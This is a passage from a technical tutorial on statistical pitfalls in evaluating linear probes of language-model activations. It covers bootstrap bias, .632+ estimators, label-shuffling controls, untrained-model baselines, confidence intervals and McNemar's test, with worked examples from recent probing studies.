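They draw people rather than messages, so all of a person's messages enter a training set together. Nobody in the pool is also in the test set. In the main text they report recording the standard error of the ten scores, but in the caption to a diagram of the same procedure they call it the standard deviation. With ten scores, the standard deviation is √10 (about 3.2) times the standard error, so it matters which one an error bar shows.

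Ganesan and colleagues write that they resampled "to arrive at a conservative estimate of performance". A conservative estimate tends to fall below the true value, which here is the average score of probes trained on n different people. Whether theirs does depends mainly on how often they draw the same person more than once.

### How many different examples a resample contains

Suppose the pool has M examples. A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/M, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The example therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. Adding this up over all M examples gives the expected number of different examples in the resample:

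M(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ).

When n = M, the term (1 − 1/M)ⁿ is close to 1/e, or 0.368, unless M is very small. So a resample as large as the pool contains about 63.2% of its examples. The table applies the formula to the three pools that Ganesan and colleagues used.

| Pool | M | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 10,000 | 99.5 | 488 | 952 | 6,321 |
| Essay writers | 9,217 | 99.5 | 487 | 948 | 5,826 |
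| Reddit users (suicide risk) | 496 | 90.6 | 315 | 430 | 314 |

On the Facebook tasks, 100 draws with replacement contain an average of only 0.5 repeats, whereas 496 draws on the suicide-risk task leave out more than a third of the pool.

The plots for suicide risk go up to n = 1,000, although the pool has only 496 people. A training set of 1,000 draws contains about 430 different people, most of them more than once, so its score can't show how well a probe would do with 1,000 labelled people. Going from 500 to 1,000 draws adds about 115 people, so the curve may look flat even if 500 new people would have helped a lot. Repeated rows can also change the effect of the penalty. Duplicating every row doubles the total loss, which has the same effect as halving λ in the ridge formula, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the number of people.

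The number of different examples still overstates how much a resample contains, because some examples count once and others three or four times. The mean of a single column of the embedding shows the effect. If the column has variance σ², its mean over n draws from a random pool of M examples has variance

σ²(1/n + 1/M − 1/(nM)).

This is the variance of a mean over nM/(n + M − 1) different examples. So 100 draws from 10,000 examples give the same variance as about 99 different examples, and 100 draws from 100 give the same variance as about 50.

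*Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) cites calculations from *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (Efron, 1983) on classifiers trained on n draws with replacement from n examples and tested on the examples not drawn. The average error of these classifiers is close to that of classifiers trained on half the examples, even though the draws include about 63.2% of the examples on average.

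### What the repeats cost in accuracy

A learning curve shows how much accuracy is lost because of the missing examples. On Buckmann and Hill's average curve, accuracy rises from 0.75 with 30 examples to 0.80 with 100. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives 0.78 with 63 examples and 0.77 with 50. A bootstrap estimate from 100 draws out of a pool of 100 examples is therefore about 0.02 to 0.03 too low. With 100 draws out of a pool of 10,000, the loss on the same curve is less than 0.001.

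For the Facebook tasks, the estimate at n = 100 is nearly unbiased, so calling it conservative is misleading. At n = 10,000, the resamples leave out over a third of the pool, but learning curves are usually flat at that size, so the loss in accuracy is probably small too.

The estimate is conservative only if the score rises with the number of examples. An unpenalised regression can get worse as n approaches d, and repeats in a resample can then improve its score by leaving fewer different examples. Suppose d = 100 and the pool has 90 examples whose inputs are independent and normally distributed, with signal and noise variances of 1. A regression on all 90 has an extra error of 10.0 from noise and misses 10% of the signal. A resample of 90 contains about 57 different examples, so the error from noise falls to 1.4 but the missed share rises to 43%. The total extra error is 10.1 for the whole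 pool and 1.8 for the resample, so the bootstrap would make this regression look much better than it is. A well-chosen penalty removes this problem.

### Copies in both training and test data

Resampling can badly inflate a probe's score if it puts copies of training examples in the test data. Suppose a researcher draws M rows with replacement from M labelled texts and only then splits them into 80% training and 20% test data. Each test row has a chance of about 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%, of having a copy in the training data. A probe that fits its training data perfectly gets all of these copies right, even if the labels are random. With random labels and two equally common classes, its expected accuracy would be 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.78, compared with 0.5 on new texts.

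Jiang and Simon, in *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, measured this effect on simulated data with 20 patients, 800 genes and a diagnosis unrelated to any gene. They tested an earlier method that draws 20 patients with replacement and then runs leave-one-out cross-validation on the resample. With a linear classifier on ten selected genes, the average estimated error was 0.205, while the true error was 0.500.

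When a researcher chooses λ by cross-validation inside a resample, copies of the same text in different folds also make a weak penalty look too good. The researcher can avoid this by putting all copies of a text in the same fold, or by keeping one row per text and weighting it by the number of times the text was drawn. With 100 draws from 10,000 texts, copies are so rare that this hardly matters.

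Some researchers fit the probe to a resample and then score it on the whole pool. If n = M, the probe was trained on 63% of the examples it is scored on. Jiang and Simon also tested this method with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patient the diagnosis of the most similar training patient and so never errs on a patient it was trained on. With 20 patients, a resample leaves out 35.8% of them on average. The classifier's error on the left-out patients was 0.541, so its error on all 20 should be 0.358 × 0.541 = 0.194, which matches the simulation result.

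Ganesan and colleagues avoid both mistakes by keeping a separate test set. But they compared seven embedding lengths on that test set and picked the best, so its score is slightly too high.

For suicide risk, the upward bias from choosing the best length on the test set probably outweighs the downward bias from repeats in the bootstrap samples. With 125 test subjects, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.045. If all seven lengths were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best score would be about 0.02 too high on average. Repeats at n = 100 lower the score by less than 0.01, judging by the slope of the RoBERTa scores between 100 and 500 people. The task uses macro-F1 rather than accuracy, so the calculation is only a guide. More resamples would not reduce the upward bias, because every probe is tested on the same 125 people. Choosing λ or the layer on the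 test set causes the same bias.

### The .632 and .632+ estimators

A researcher with 100 labelled texts and no separate test set can test each probe on the texts left out of its resample. The leave-one-out bootstrap averages each text's errors over all probes trained without that text, then averages the results over all texts. With 50 resamples, each text gets about 18 such predictions. The resulting error estimate, E₁, is usually too high because each probe is trained on fewer different texts than a final probe trained on all 100.

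The error of the final probe on its own training texts, E₀, is too low. Efron therefore proposed a weighted average of the two, the .632 estimator:

0.368 E₀ + 0.632 E₁.

This estimate fails when the probe fits its training data perfectly. With random labels and two equally common classes, E₀ is 0 and E₁ is 0.5, so the estimated error is 0.316 when it should be 0.5. Linear probes often fit perfectly because their training data are separable.

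The .632+ estimator of Efron and Tibshirani gives E₁ more weight when there is more overfitting. It starts from γ, the error one would expect if the labels had nothing to do with the inputs. For two classes,

γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q,

where p is the share of texts with a positive label and q is the share that the probe predicts to be positive. Then

R = (E₁ − E₀)/(γ − E₀),

w = 0.632/(1 − 0.368R),

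and the estimated error is (1 − w)E₀ + wE₁. Efron and Tibshirani cap E₁ at γ and keep R between 0 and 1. With random labels, R and w are both 1, so the estimate is the correct 0.5.

For example, a probe with a training error of 0, an E₁ of 0.23 and a γ of 0.5 has an R of 0.46 and a w of 0.76. Its .632+ estimate is therefore 0.175, and its plain .632 estimate is 0.145. If the probe follows the average curve of Buckmann and Hill, and training on a resample is as effective as training on 50 texts, its true error when trained on all 100 texts is about 0.20. E₁ is then too high by about 0.03, and the .632+ estimate is too low by about 0.025.

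Efron and Tibshirani compared .632+ with leave-one-out cross-validation in 24 simulation experiments. In the median experiment, the root-mean-square error of .632+ was 78% of that of cross-validation. Part of this advantage comes from the cap on E₁, which helps most when there is no signal, as in seven of the experiments. All 24 had more examples than dimensions, so they are weak evidence of how .632+ would perform for a probe with 100 texts and 4,096 dimensions.

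Jiang and Simon's simulations are closer to that case. The next table gives the mean error estimates for their linear classifier over 1,000 simulated datasets of 20 patients and 800 genes, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Estimator | No genes differ between classes | 2% of genes differ |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.500 | 0.184 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap, E₁ | 0.538 (0.059) | 0.359 (0.098) |
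| .632 | 0.344 (0.039) | 0.229 (0.064) |
| .632+ | 0.516 (0.054) | 0.318 (0.111) |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0.527 (0.206) | 0.206 (0.152) |
| Adjusted bootstrap | 0.534 (0.128) | 0.237 (0.133) |

When some genes differ, .632+ estimates the error as 0.318, but the true error is 0.184. With only 20 patients, leaving out a third or more of them raises the error a lot, and .632+ does not fully correct for this. In the probe example above, the .632+ estimate was too low. The direction of its bias depends on how steep the learning curve is at n, which the formula does not measure.

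The adjusted bootstrap in the last row does use the slope. Jiang and Simon leave out one patient at a time and draw training sets of 0.75 to 10 times n from the others. Drawing 2n times gives about 0.865n different patients, and drawing 3n times gives 0.95n. They then fit a curve of the form

error = a·m^(−c) + b,

where m is the number of different patients and a, b and c are fitted constants, and read off the error at m = n. This is a sensible use for drawing more examples than the pool contains, as in the suicide-risk task with 1,000 draws.

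On real data from lymphoma patients, with n = 20 and 7,399 genes, the adjusted bootstrap overestimated the error by 14%, compared with 33% for .632+ and 55% for the leave-one-out bootstrap. But in the simulation with a signal, its mean squared error was only slightly lower than that of leave-one-out cross-validation (0.016 against 0.019). The difference was larger without a signal (0.018 against 0.043).

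The .632 formulas were designed for errors that can be averaged over examples, but AUROC, macro-F1 and Pearson's r depend on the whole set of predictions. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) excludes AUROC from its comparison of 13 interval methods for this reason. For these measures, one can compute the score on the texts left out of each resample, average the scores over resamples, and report the result as somewhat pessimistic.

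### What the error bar leaves out

The mean accuracy over bootstrap resamples can be conservative while its error bar is far too narrow. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues distinguish the error of one fitted model from the average error of models that the same method would produce from new samples of size n. Someone about to use a particular probe needs to know the error of that probe, but learning curves show the average error, and the mean over resamples estimates the average too.

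Suppose ten resamples give scores with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error of their mean is 0.0095, and with 1,000 resamples it would be 0.0009. The standard error measures only how precisely the mean estimates the average score over all possible resamples from this pool, with this test set and this PCA. If a colleague labels a single set of n texts and trains a probe on it, the probe's score will still have a standard deviation of about 0.03, however many resamples were run.

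Running more resamples changes none of those three. For the suicide-risk task, the 125 test subjects alone contribute an error of roughly 0.045 to an accuracy near 0.5. For gender on Facebook, with 5,000 test subjects, the error is about 0.005. An interval based only on the ten scores leaves out both of these errors and the variation that would come from fitting PCA on other texts.

In Efron and Tibshirani's simulations of the leave-one-out bootstrap, using only 50 resamples typically added an error with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the choice of the original sample contributed about 0.10. Infinitely many resamples would have reduced the total standard deviation from 0.100 to 0.098.

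Fifty resamples are thus enough to estimate the mean, but an error bar that accounts for variation between samples needs more. Efron and Tibshirani's formula estimates this error from the same resamples by measuring how strongly each example influences the result. For one dataset of 20 examples, the formula gave 0.187 from the first 50 resamples, 0.131 from the first 100 and 0.100 from all 1,000, compared with an actual standard deviation of 0.110 across simulated datasets.

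Overlap between resamples also affects what the spread of their scores measures. A person in one Facebook training set of 100 has a 1% chance of being in another, so the ten sets are almost separate samples, and their scores vary about as much as those of ten separate studies using the same test set. When n = M, the chance is 63%, and the spread reflects how sensitive the probe is to reweighting one sample. Whether that spread matches the variation between separate samples depends on n and d.

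### Bootstrap error estimates when n is near or below d

*Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression* (Clarté, Vandenbroucque et al., 2024) calculates how well resampling estimates the bias and variance of the weights in ridge and logistic regression. It assumes that n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, that the inputs are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, and that the labels depend on a linear function of the inputs. Under these assumptions, the estimates become reliable only when n is much larger than d.

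For ridge regression with n well above d, the bootstrap converges to the true variance faster than the other methods, but it is worse at estimating bias. The true squared bias shrinks in proportion to (d/n)², while the bootstrap estimate of it shrinks in proportion to (d/n)⁴, so the bootstrap estimate is close to zero when some bias remains. Clarté and colleagues recommend estimating bias by subsampling or by the jackknife, which refits the model with one example left out at a time.

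When n is closer to d and the probe is fitted without a penalty, the bootstrap overestimates the variance. Their formula implies that its estimate is 2.9 times the true value at n = 2d (8,192 labelled texts for a 4,096-dimensional embedding) and 1.12 times at n = 5d. Because resampling repeats some examples, a resample from n = 2d examples contains only about 1.26d distinct ones, which puts it much closer to the error peak at n = d than the original sample is.

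When n < d and the regularization penalty is close to zero, the bootstrap underestimates the variance. Subsampling and the jackknife estimate it more accurately. The residual bootstrap does particularly badly. It keeps the inputs fixed and generates new labels by adding noise to the model's predictions. It estimates the amount of noise from the training errors, so if the model fits its training data perfectly, the noise estimate is zero.

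The best penalty reduces these problems but does not remove them. When n is less than d, resampling estimates still do not converge to the right values, however large n and d become. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

These results concern a probe's weights, not its accuracy. Two probes can have quite different weights but nearly the same accuracy, so an error bar for accuracy may be better than one for the weights. Real embeddings also concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which may make the effective ratio of examples to dimensions higher than n/d. Clarté and colleagues leave the effect of this structure open. Until someone settles it, there is little reason to trust an error bar from bootstrapping 100 texts, particularly for the weights.

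Their analysis concerns resamples from a single sample of size n. The Facebook experiments had a pool a hundred times as large as each training set, so the analysis doesn't count against them, even at n = 100 and d = 768.

### Subsampling, cross-validation and when to use each

Subsampling draws n examples from the pool without replacement, so each training set has n distinct examples. This avoids the lower accuracy estimates that repeated examples cause, and it prevents copies of the same example from ending up in different folds. It also needs no extra computation, so it is the better default for learning curves. When the pool is at least ten times n, a bootstrap resample has at most about 5% fewer distinct examples than a subsample, and the two methods give almost the same mean accuracy.

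Large subsamples overlap heavily, so their scores vary too little. For a statistic that behaves like an average, the variance across subsamples is only 1 − n/M of the variance across separate samples. With n = 400 people drawn from a pool of M = 496, that is 19% of the variance, or 44% of the standard deviation. Clarté and colleagues correct their variance estimates by dividing them by 1 − n/M. This correction is less reliable when n/d is small, and it cannot be used when n = M, because every subsample is then the whole pool and the variance across subsamples is zero.

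If all the labelled texts are needed for training, repeated cross-validation is the better choice. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues report a consensus among earlier studies that ten-fold cross-validation, often repeated with new random folds, generally gives reliable estimates. With 100 texts, ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90, which lowers accuracy by about 0.004 on Buckmann and Hill's average curve. Five-fold trains on 80, which lowers it by about 0.01. Both losses are much smaller than the 0.02 to 0.03 for a bootstrap sample of 100 draws from the 100 texts.

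Error bars for cross-validated accuracy are also hard to calculate, because the folds share most of their training data and so their scores are not independent. No formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation for every kind of data. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* estimates this variance by resampling the data and repeating the cross-validation on each resample.

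This 2023 paper uses a random-effects model to reduce the computation that bootstrap resampling normally needs. In its simulation of a lasso-penalised logistic regression with many inputs, the intervals performed well even at moderate sample sizes.

A researcher with a large labelled dataset can measure the uncertainty of a small study directly. Buckmann and Hill drew 250 sets of each size, ran cross-validation with up to 20 folds on each set, and plotted the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the accuracies. Each set was used for both training and testing, so the range includes chance variation in both the training and test examples. They rejected sets with fewer than two examples of any class, because otherwise a fold could have left no examples of that class for training.

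| Situation | Method | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Pool at least ten times n, with a separate test set | Subsampling, or the bootstrap | Mean and standard deviation over training sets, plus the uncertainty from the test set |
| Learning curve that reaches a large part of the pool | Subsampling, up to about half the pool | Mean at each n, with a warning that the spread is too small at the largest sizes |
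| One labelled set, all of it needed for training | Repeated ten-fold cross-validation | Mean over repeats, without treating the folds as independent |
| One small labelled set with n above the number of dimensions | Cross-validation, with .632+ as a check | Both estimates if they differ |

For a small labelled set with n below d, .632+ is a poor substitute for cross-validation because it can be biased upward or downward. The leave-one-out bootstrap is more useful as a cautious estimate of accuracy, provided the probe has a reasonable penalty and the researcher repeats every step that uses the labels, including the choice of λ, k and layer, inside each resample.

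## Telling a real signal from chance, and one probe from another

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, fitted ridge classifiers to the hidden states of nine language models on 48 prompts. Half the prompts were about topics politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and half were matched controls. The classifiers labelled all 48 prompts correctly in every layer Frank tested. Frank reports this training accuracy to show that it means little, because a hyperplane can separate any 48 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions.

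On Qwen3-8B, the same kind of classifier also scored 100% at telling food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, with eight prompts per topic. When Frank shuffled the political labels, the classifier still scored 100% in every layer from the third onwards.

The unrelated topics and the shuffled labels are different controls. Qwen3-8B probably represents the difference between food and technology, so a probe trained to separate those topics might also do well on new prompts. The unrelated-topic control shows only that political sensitivity is no easier to separate than an ordinary topic. Shuffled labels contain no signal, so any score above chance has to come from the method.

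### Held-out data and shuffled labels

Scoring the probe on held-out prompts rules out memorisation. In Frank's six-fold cross-validation, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while accuracy with the real labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models.

Shuffling also gives a significance test. Repeat the whole procedure on, say, 200 random shuffles and count how many score at least as high as the real labels. The p-value is

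(1 + that count)/(1 + number of shuffles),

so with 200 shuffles it can't be lower than 0.005. The procedure must include every choice that uses the labels. If the researcher reports the best of many layers, for example, that choice raises the expected score above 0.50 even with random labels.

Shuffling labels can reveal copies of a text that are in both the training and test sets, but only if all copies of a text share one random label. This requires shuffling the labels of the original texts before splitting or resampling. Leaked copies then push the score above chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels, which can't reveal such copies. The probe memorises a random label for the training copy, but the test copy keeps its true label, so the score stays near 50%.

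Hewitt and Liang introduced a related check, the control task, in 2019. They probed individual words and gave each word one random label that it kept wherever it occurred, so a probe can do well on the control task in held-out sentences just by recognising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a task with random labels. When every input is a different text, the control task is the same as shuffling the labels, and selectivity is accuracy minus chance.

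Selectivity can change the ranking of results. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used small neural-network probes and counted a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. For the colours of objects, the probe on a Llama model scored 0.82 and its control scored 0.88. The control matched or beat the real probe on this task in all six models. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by ranking the common colours first, whatever the object was. For the capitals of countries, the probe on the same Llama model scored 0.40 and its control scored 0.13, so the 0.40 is better evidence of a real signal than the 0.82 for colours.

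Some researchers compare their probe with random directions instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary user prompts. At the best layer their probes had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed near 0.5 in every layer. The average over random directions must be 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The spread is therefore more informative, and it was narrow. So an arbitrary direction would not have separated these prompts, but the probe could still have detected some other difference between them, such as their format.

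### An untrained model

A probe can score higher on real labels than on shuffled ones even if the language model has learned nothing. An untrained transformer, with random weights, still turns different texts into different vectors. At its input layer, the inner product of two texts' average token vectors mostly reflects how many words the texts share, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A ridge probe uses the embeddings only through such inner products, so it can learn which words go with which label.

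*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance in cross-validation. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should compare a trained network with a randomised one, because many effects are large relative to chance but not relative to a random network.

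Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, ran both controls on OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming code. For each of 164 elements of Python, a probe had to distinguish real uses from places where the same word had another role. The real uses of "for" were loops, and the other places were strings, comments and names that contain the word.

| Condition | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 |
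| Untrained model | 0.653 |
| After 4 billion training tokens | 0.998 |
| After 84 billion training tokens | 0.999 |
| End of training | 0.999 |

Training produced a gain of about 0.35, but comparing the trained model only with chance would put the gain at 0.50. The untrained baseline also depends on where the vectors come from. It was 0.802 on the units inside each layer's small neural network, which Wilam probed for 31 of the elements.

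The large gain over the untrained model shows that training made the distinction easier to read, but it doesn't show which cue the probe uses. For eight kinds of statement, including loops, the surrounding code differed between the two sets of prompts more than Wilam's design allowed. A trained model may represent that surrounding code better too.

### Word counts and word vectors

A text-only baseline shows how much of the score the wording alone can explain. The usual version counts how often each word occurs in a text, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fits four text-only classifiers on the same folds as its probes. One uses single words, one adds pairs of neighbouring words, one uses short runs of characters, and one uses the length of the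 prompt. Length is worth including because it often differs between classes and is easy to overlook.

*Structured but Silent* compared probes with text-only classifiers on predicting which capabilities a query requires, counting a prediction as correct only if every part of the label was right. On the main test, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and the text-only classifiers scored 83% to 86%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probe dropped to 60.5% and the text-only classifiers to between 36% and 39%. So the probe used more than surface cues in the wording, but its main test score alone would overstate its accuracy when those cues are misleading.

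The baseline also helps compare tasks. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, using pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. The probe accuracies below are averages over the model's 16 layers.

| What separates the sentences | Word counts | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
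| One morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Mild words that change an act's moral meaning | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The probe for loaded words scores far higher than the one for grammar, but it improves less on the score from word counts alone, partly because that score is already only 0.14 below the maximum.

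Word vectors are a stronger baseline. A static word vector summarises which other words a word tends to occur with and is the same in every sentence. Barenholtz applied the same ridge probe to transformer activations and to two kinds of static vectors for the names of places and historical figures. The first kind is the average of the vectors of the words in a name. The second kind, called entity vectors, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have different vectors. R² in the table is the share of the variance in the outcome that the probe explains.

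| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Averaged word vectors reach about half to two thirds of Llama's R². Entity vectors match Pythia on places and come close to Llama on years of death. An R² of 0.79 for places therefore isn't evidence that a model has anything like a map.

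The baseline doesn't explain everything, though. Pythia's median error is about half that of the entity vectors at nearly the same R². The entity vectors also have an advantage, because each one is already matched to the right person or place, whereas a transformer has to identify the person or place from the name.

R² is a coarse measure here as well. Placing every location at its country's average coordinates gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a probe can score very well just by getting the country right. Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true positions was only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude.

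Barenholtz found the same pattern for inner states. Averaged word vectors separated sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Other researchers had reported 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models, and 0.73 for a keyword classifier. Word vectors also identified the correct emotion out of twelve in 41% to 51% of stories whose writer was told not to name the emotion, compared with about 8% by chance. Leaving out the emotion word evidently leaves related vocabulary in the story, so neither a ban on key words nor a keyword baseline rules out an explanation based on word associations.

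### Held-out kinds of text

A random split tests the probe on new examples of familiar kinds. To test whether it has learned something more general, one can hold out an entire kind of example. Frank trained on five of the six political topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. Frank picked that layer from the same test results. This made little difference for six of the models, but for GLM-4-9B, layers between 40% and 75% of the model's depth averaged 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at the best layer.

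Reblitz-Richardson did the same for the sentences in which mild words change the moral meaning. These came in four types, such as the same act with different motives or different targets, and the types shared almost no contrasting words. On the type left out of training, the probe was 84.8% accurate, nearly the same as on familiar types, while a word-count classifier fell to 59.8%. This is clear evidence that the two relied on different information, since leaving out a type removed most of what the word-count classifier used but almost nothing the probe used.

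The language-proficiency probes in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* failed this test. On corpora included in training, they beat a baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length by 0.141 in quadratic weighted kappa. On corpora left out of training, the lead shrank to 0.043.

The cause of the drop is hard to identify because a new corpus often differs in language, essay topics and grading method at once. One corpus also consisted almost entirely of two neighbouring grades. With so little variation to predict, kappa tends to be low even if the typical error is no larger.

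No representation passed Barenholtz's version of the test for places. He held out one continent at a time, and R² was negative for both the transformers and the static vectors, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average position. This test is very demanding because the probe has to extrapolate to coordinates absent from its training data. When he held out blocks of years, R² for the year of death was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia but negative for the static vectors. The transformers therefore had a small advantage that random splits had hidden.

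A probe can rank the classes in reverse on a new kind of text. For a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Heidari and colleagues set a cut-off using mathematics and truthfulness questions as the test prompts. On an honesty benchmark, embeddings averaged over tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers. The classes were still partly separable, but a monitor using the original cut-off would have done worse than guessing.

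### Scores too high to compare

Accuracy is little help in ranking nearly perfect probes. On 1,000 texts, a probe with an accuracy of 0.998 makes about two errors, and one with 0.999 makes about one. Wilam's probes reached this level at the first checkpoint, so accuracy could not track later changes in the model, and neither could AUROC.

Wilam also measured the margin, or how far held-out prompts lie from the probe's boundary on the correct side. The median margin rose from 3.2 in the untrained model to 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint and 16.5 at 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8. But a probe's margin also depends on the penalty and the scale of the activations, so margins are comparable across checkpoints only if both stay fixed or the researcher corrects for them.

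Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the test embeddings to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. The loaded-word probes reached about 95% accuracy by training step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000, while the amount of noise needed fell from 18.3 to 4.7. After correcting for the size of the activations, the amount went from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent change was due to scale.

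A harder test set is usually the better way to tell probes apart. Probes that all score about 0.99 on familiar texts can differ widely on misleading wording or on a type of text left out of training.

### How many test examples a score needs

Even with good controls, a score from a small test set is imprecise. If a probe classifies a share p of m independent test examples correctly, the Wilson interval for its true accuracy is

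[p + z²/(2m) ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))]/(1 + z²/m),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Buckmann and Hill use a version with a continuity correction, which makes the interval wider in small samples. The table gives both for an observed accuracy of 0.75.

| Test examples | Wilson interval | Width | Width in Buckmann and Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
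| 100 | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 250 | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many test examples. Estimating an accuracy near 0.80 to within 0.02 either way takes about 1,500.

The more accurate a probe is, the fewer examples it takes to show that it beats chance. According to Buckmann and Hill, an accuracy of 0.80 is enough at a 10% significance level with ten examples from two equally common classes. With 20 examples the threshold is 0.67, which means at least 14 correct answers, because 13 would give only 0.65.

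The Wilson interval is especially useful for perfect scores. Three of Frank's models classified every held-out prompt correctly, and their bootstrap intervals have zero width because resampling a list of correct answers can only produce more correct answers. The Wilson interval for 48 correct out of 48 runs from 0.93 to 1. Frank argues that the perfect scores are not a small-sample artefact because other models scored lower on the same prompts. That may be so, but 48 prompts are too few to distinguish a true accuracy of 1 from one of 0.95.

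The formula assumes independent examples. If the test set contains g texts from each person, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's errors on two texts by the same person, then m texts are worth about

m/(1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five texts from each of 100 people and ρ = 0.5, the 500 texts count as 167. The interval also applies only to the probe that was tested, and leaves out the variation a new training sample would add.

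### Comparing two probes on the same test set

Two probes tested on the same texts tend to find the same texts difficult. Comparing their separate intervals ignores this and makes real differences hard to see. McNemar's test uses only the texts on which exactly one of the probes is right. Suppose probes A and B give these results on 200 texts:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 150 | 20 |
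| A wrong | 8 | 22 |

A's accuracy is 0.85 and B's is 0.79. Their Wilson intervals, 0.79 to 0.89 and 0.73 to 0.84, overlap. If the probes were equally accurate, the 28 disagreements should split about evenly between them. With b texts that only A gets right and c that only B gets right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (20 − 8)²/28 = 5.14.

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.023. When there are few disagreements, calculating the probability directly, as for coin flips, is safer. Here that gives 0.036, which is still significant at the 5% level.

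The same accuracies would be weaker evidence of a difference if the probes disagreed on more texts. If only A got 38 texts right and only B got 26 right, A would still lead by 12 texts, but χ² would be 2.25 and the difference would no longer be significant.

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula with proportions instead of counts. In the first example this would give (0.10 − 0.04)²/0.14 = 0.026, which looks like no difference. Anyone using this version has to multiply the result by the number of test texts.

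McNemar's test compares two fitted probes. It doesn't show that one training method is better than another, because a different training sample could change which probe scores higher. It also works only for measures, such as accuracy, that are based on whether each text is classified correctly. For AUROC, macro-F1 or Pearson's r, one can resample the test texts, compute both probes' scores on each resample, and see how often the sign of the difference changes.

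The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 0.8. For McNemar's test, power depends on the true difference in accuracy and on how often exactly one of the two probes is right. The next table gives the approximate number of test texts needed for a power of 0.8 at the 5% significance level.

| True difference in accuracy | Exactly one probe right on 10% of texts | Exactly one probe right on 20% of texts |
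|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 310 | 630 |
| 0.02 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 0.01 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Many of the gains researchers report from changing the layer, the pooling or the number of dimensions are between 0.01 and 0.03, which is too small to confirm with a test set of a few hundred texts.

Buckmann and Hill compared their probes with GPT-4 on 17 tasks. They counted one as the clear winner on a task when the middle 90% of the accuracy differences across their repeated samples all favoured it. With up to 400 labelled texts for both training and testing, the probe was the clear winner on seven tasks and GPT-4 on three. On the other seven, one labelled sample of 400 would not have been enough to tell which was better.

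### Zhu and colleagues' method for choosing a sample size

Zhu and colleagues wanted a formula for how much data a comparison of two probes needs. Their procedure starts with a pilot study that gives the two probes' accuracies, R₁ and R₂. It then uses a result from learning theory. Let F be the number of different probes that the training procedure could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the probe that fits n training examples best is within

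√(2 ln(2F/δ)/n)

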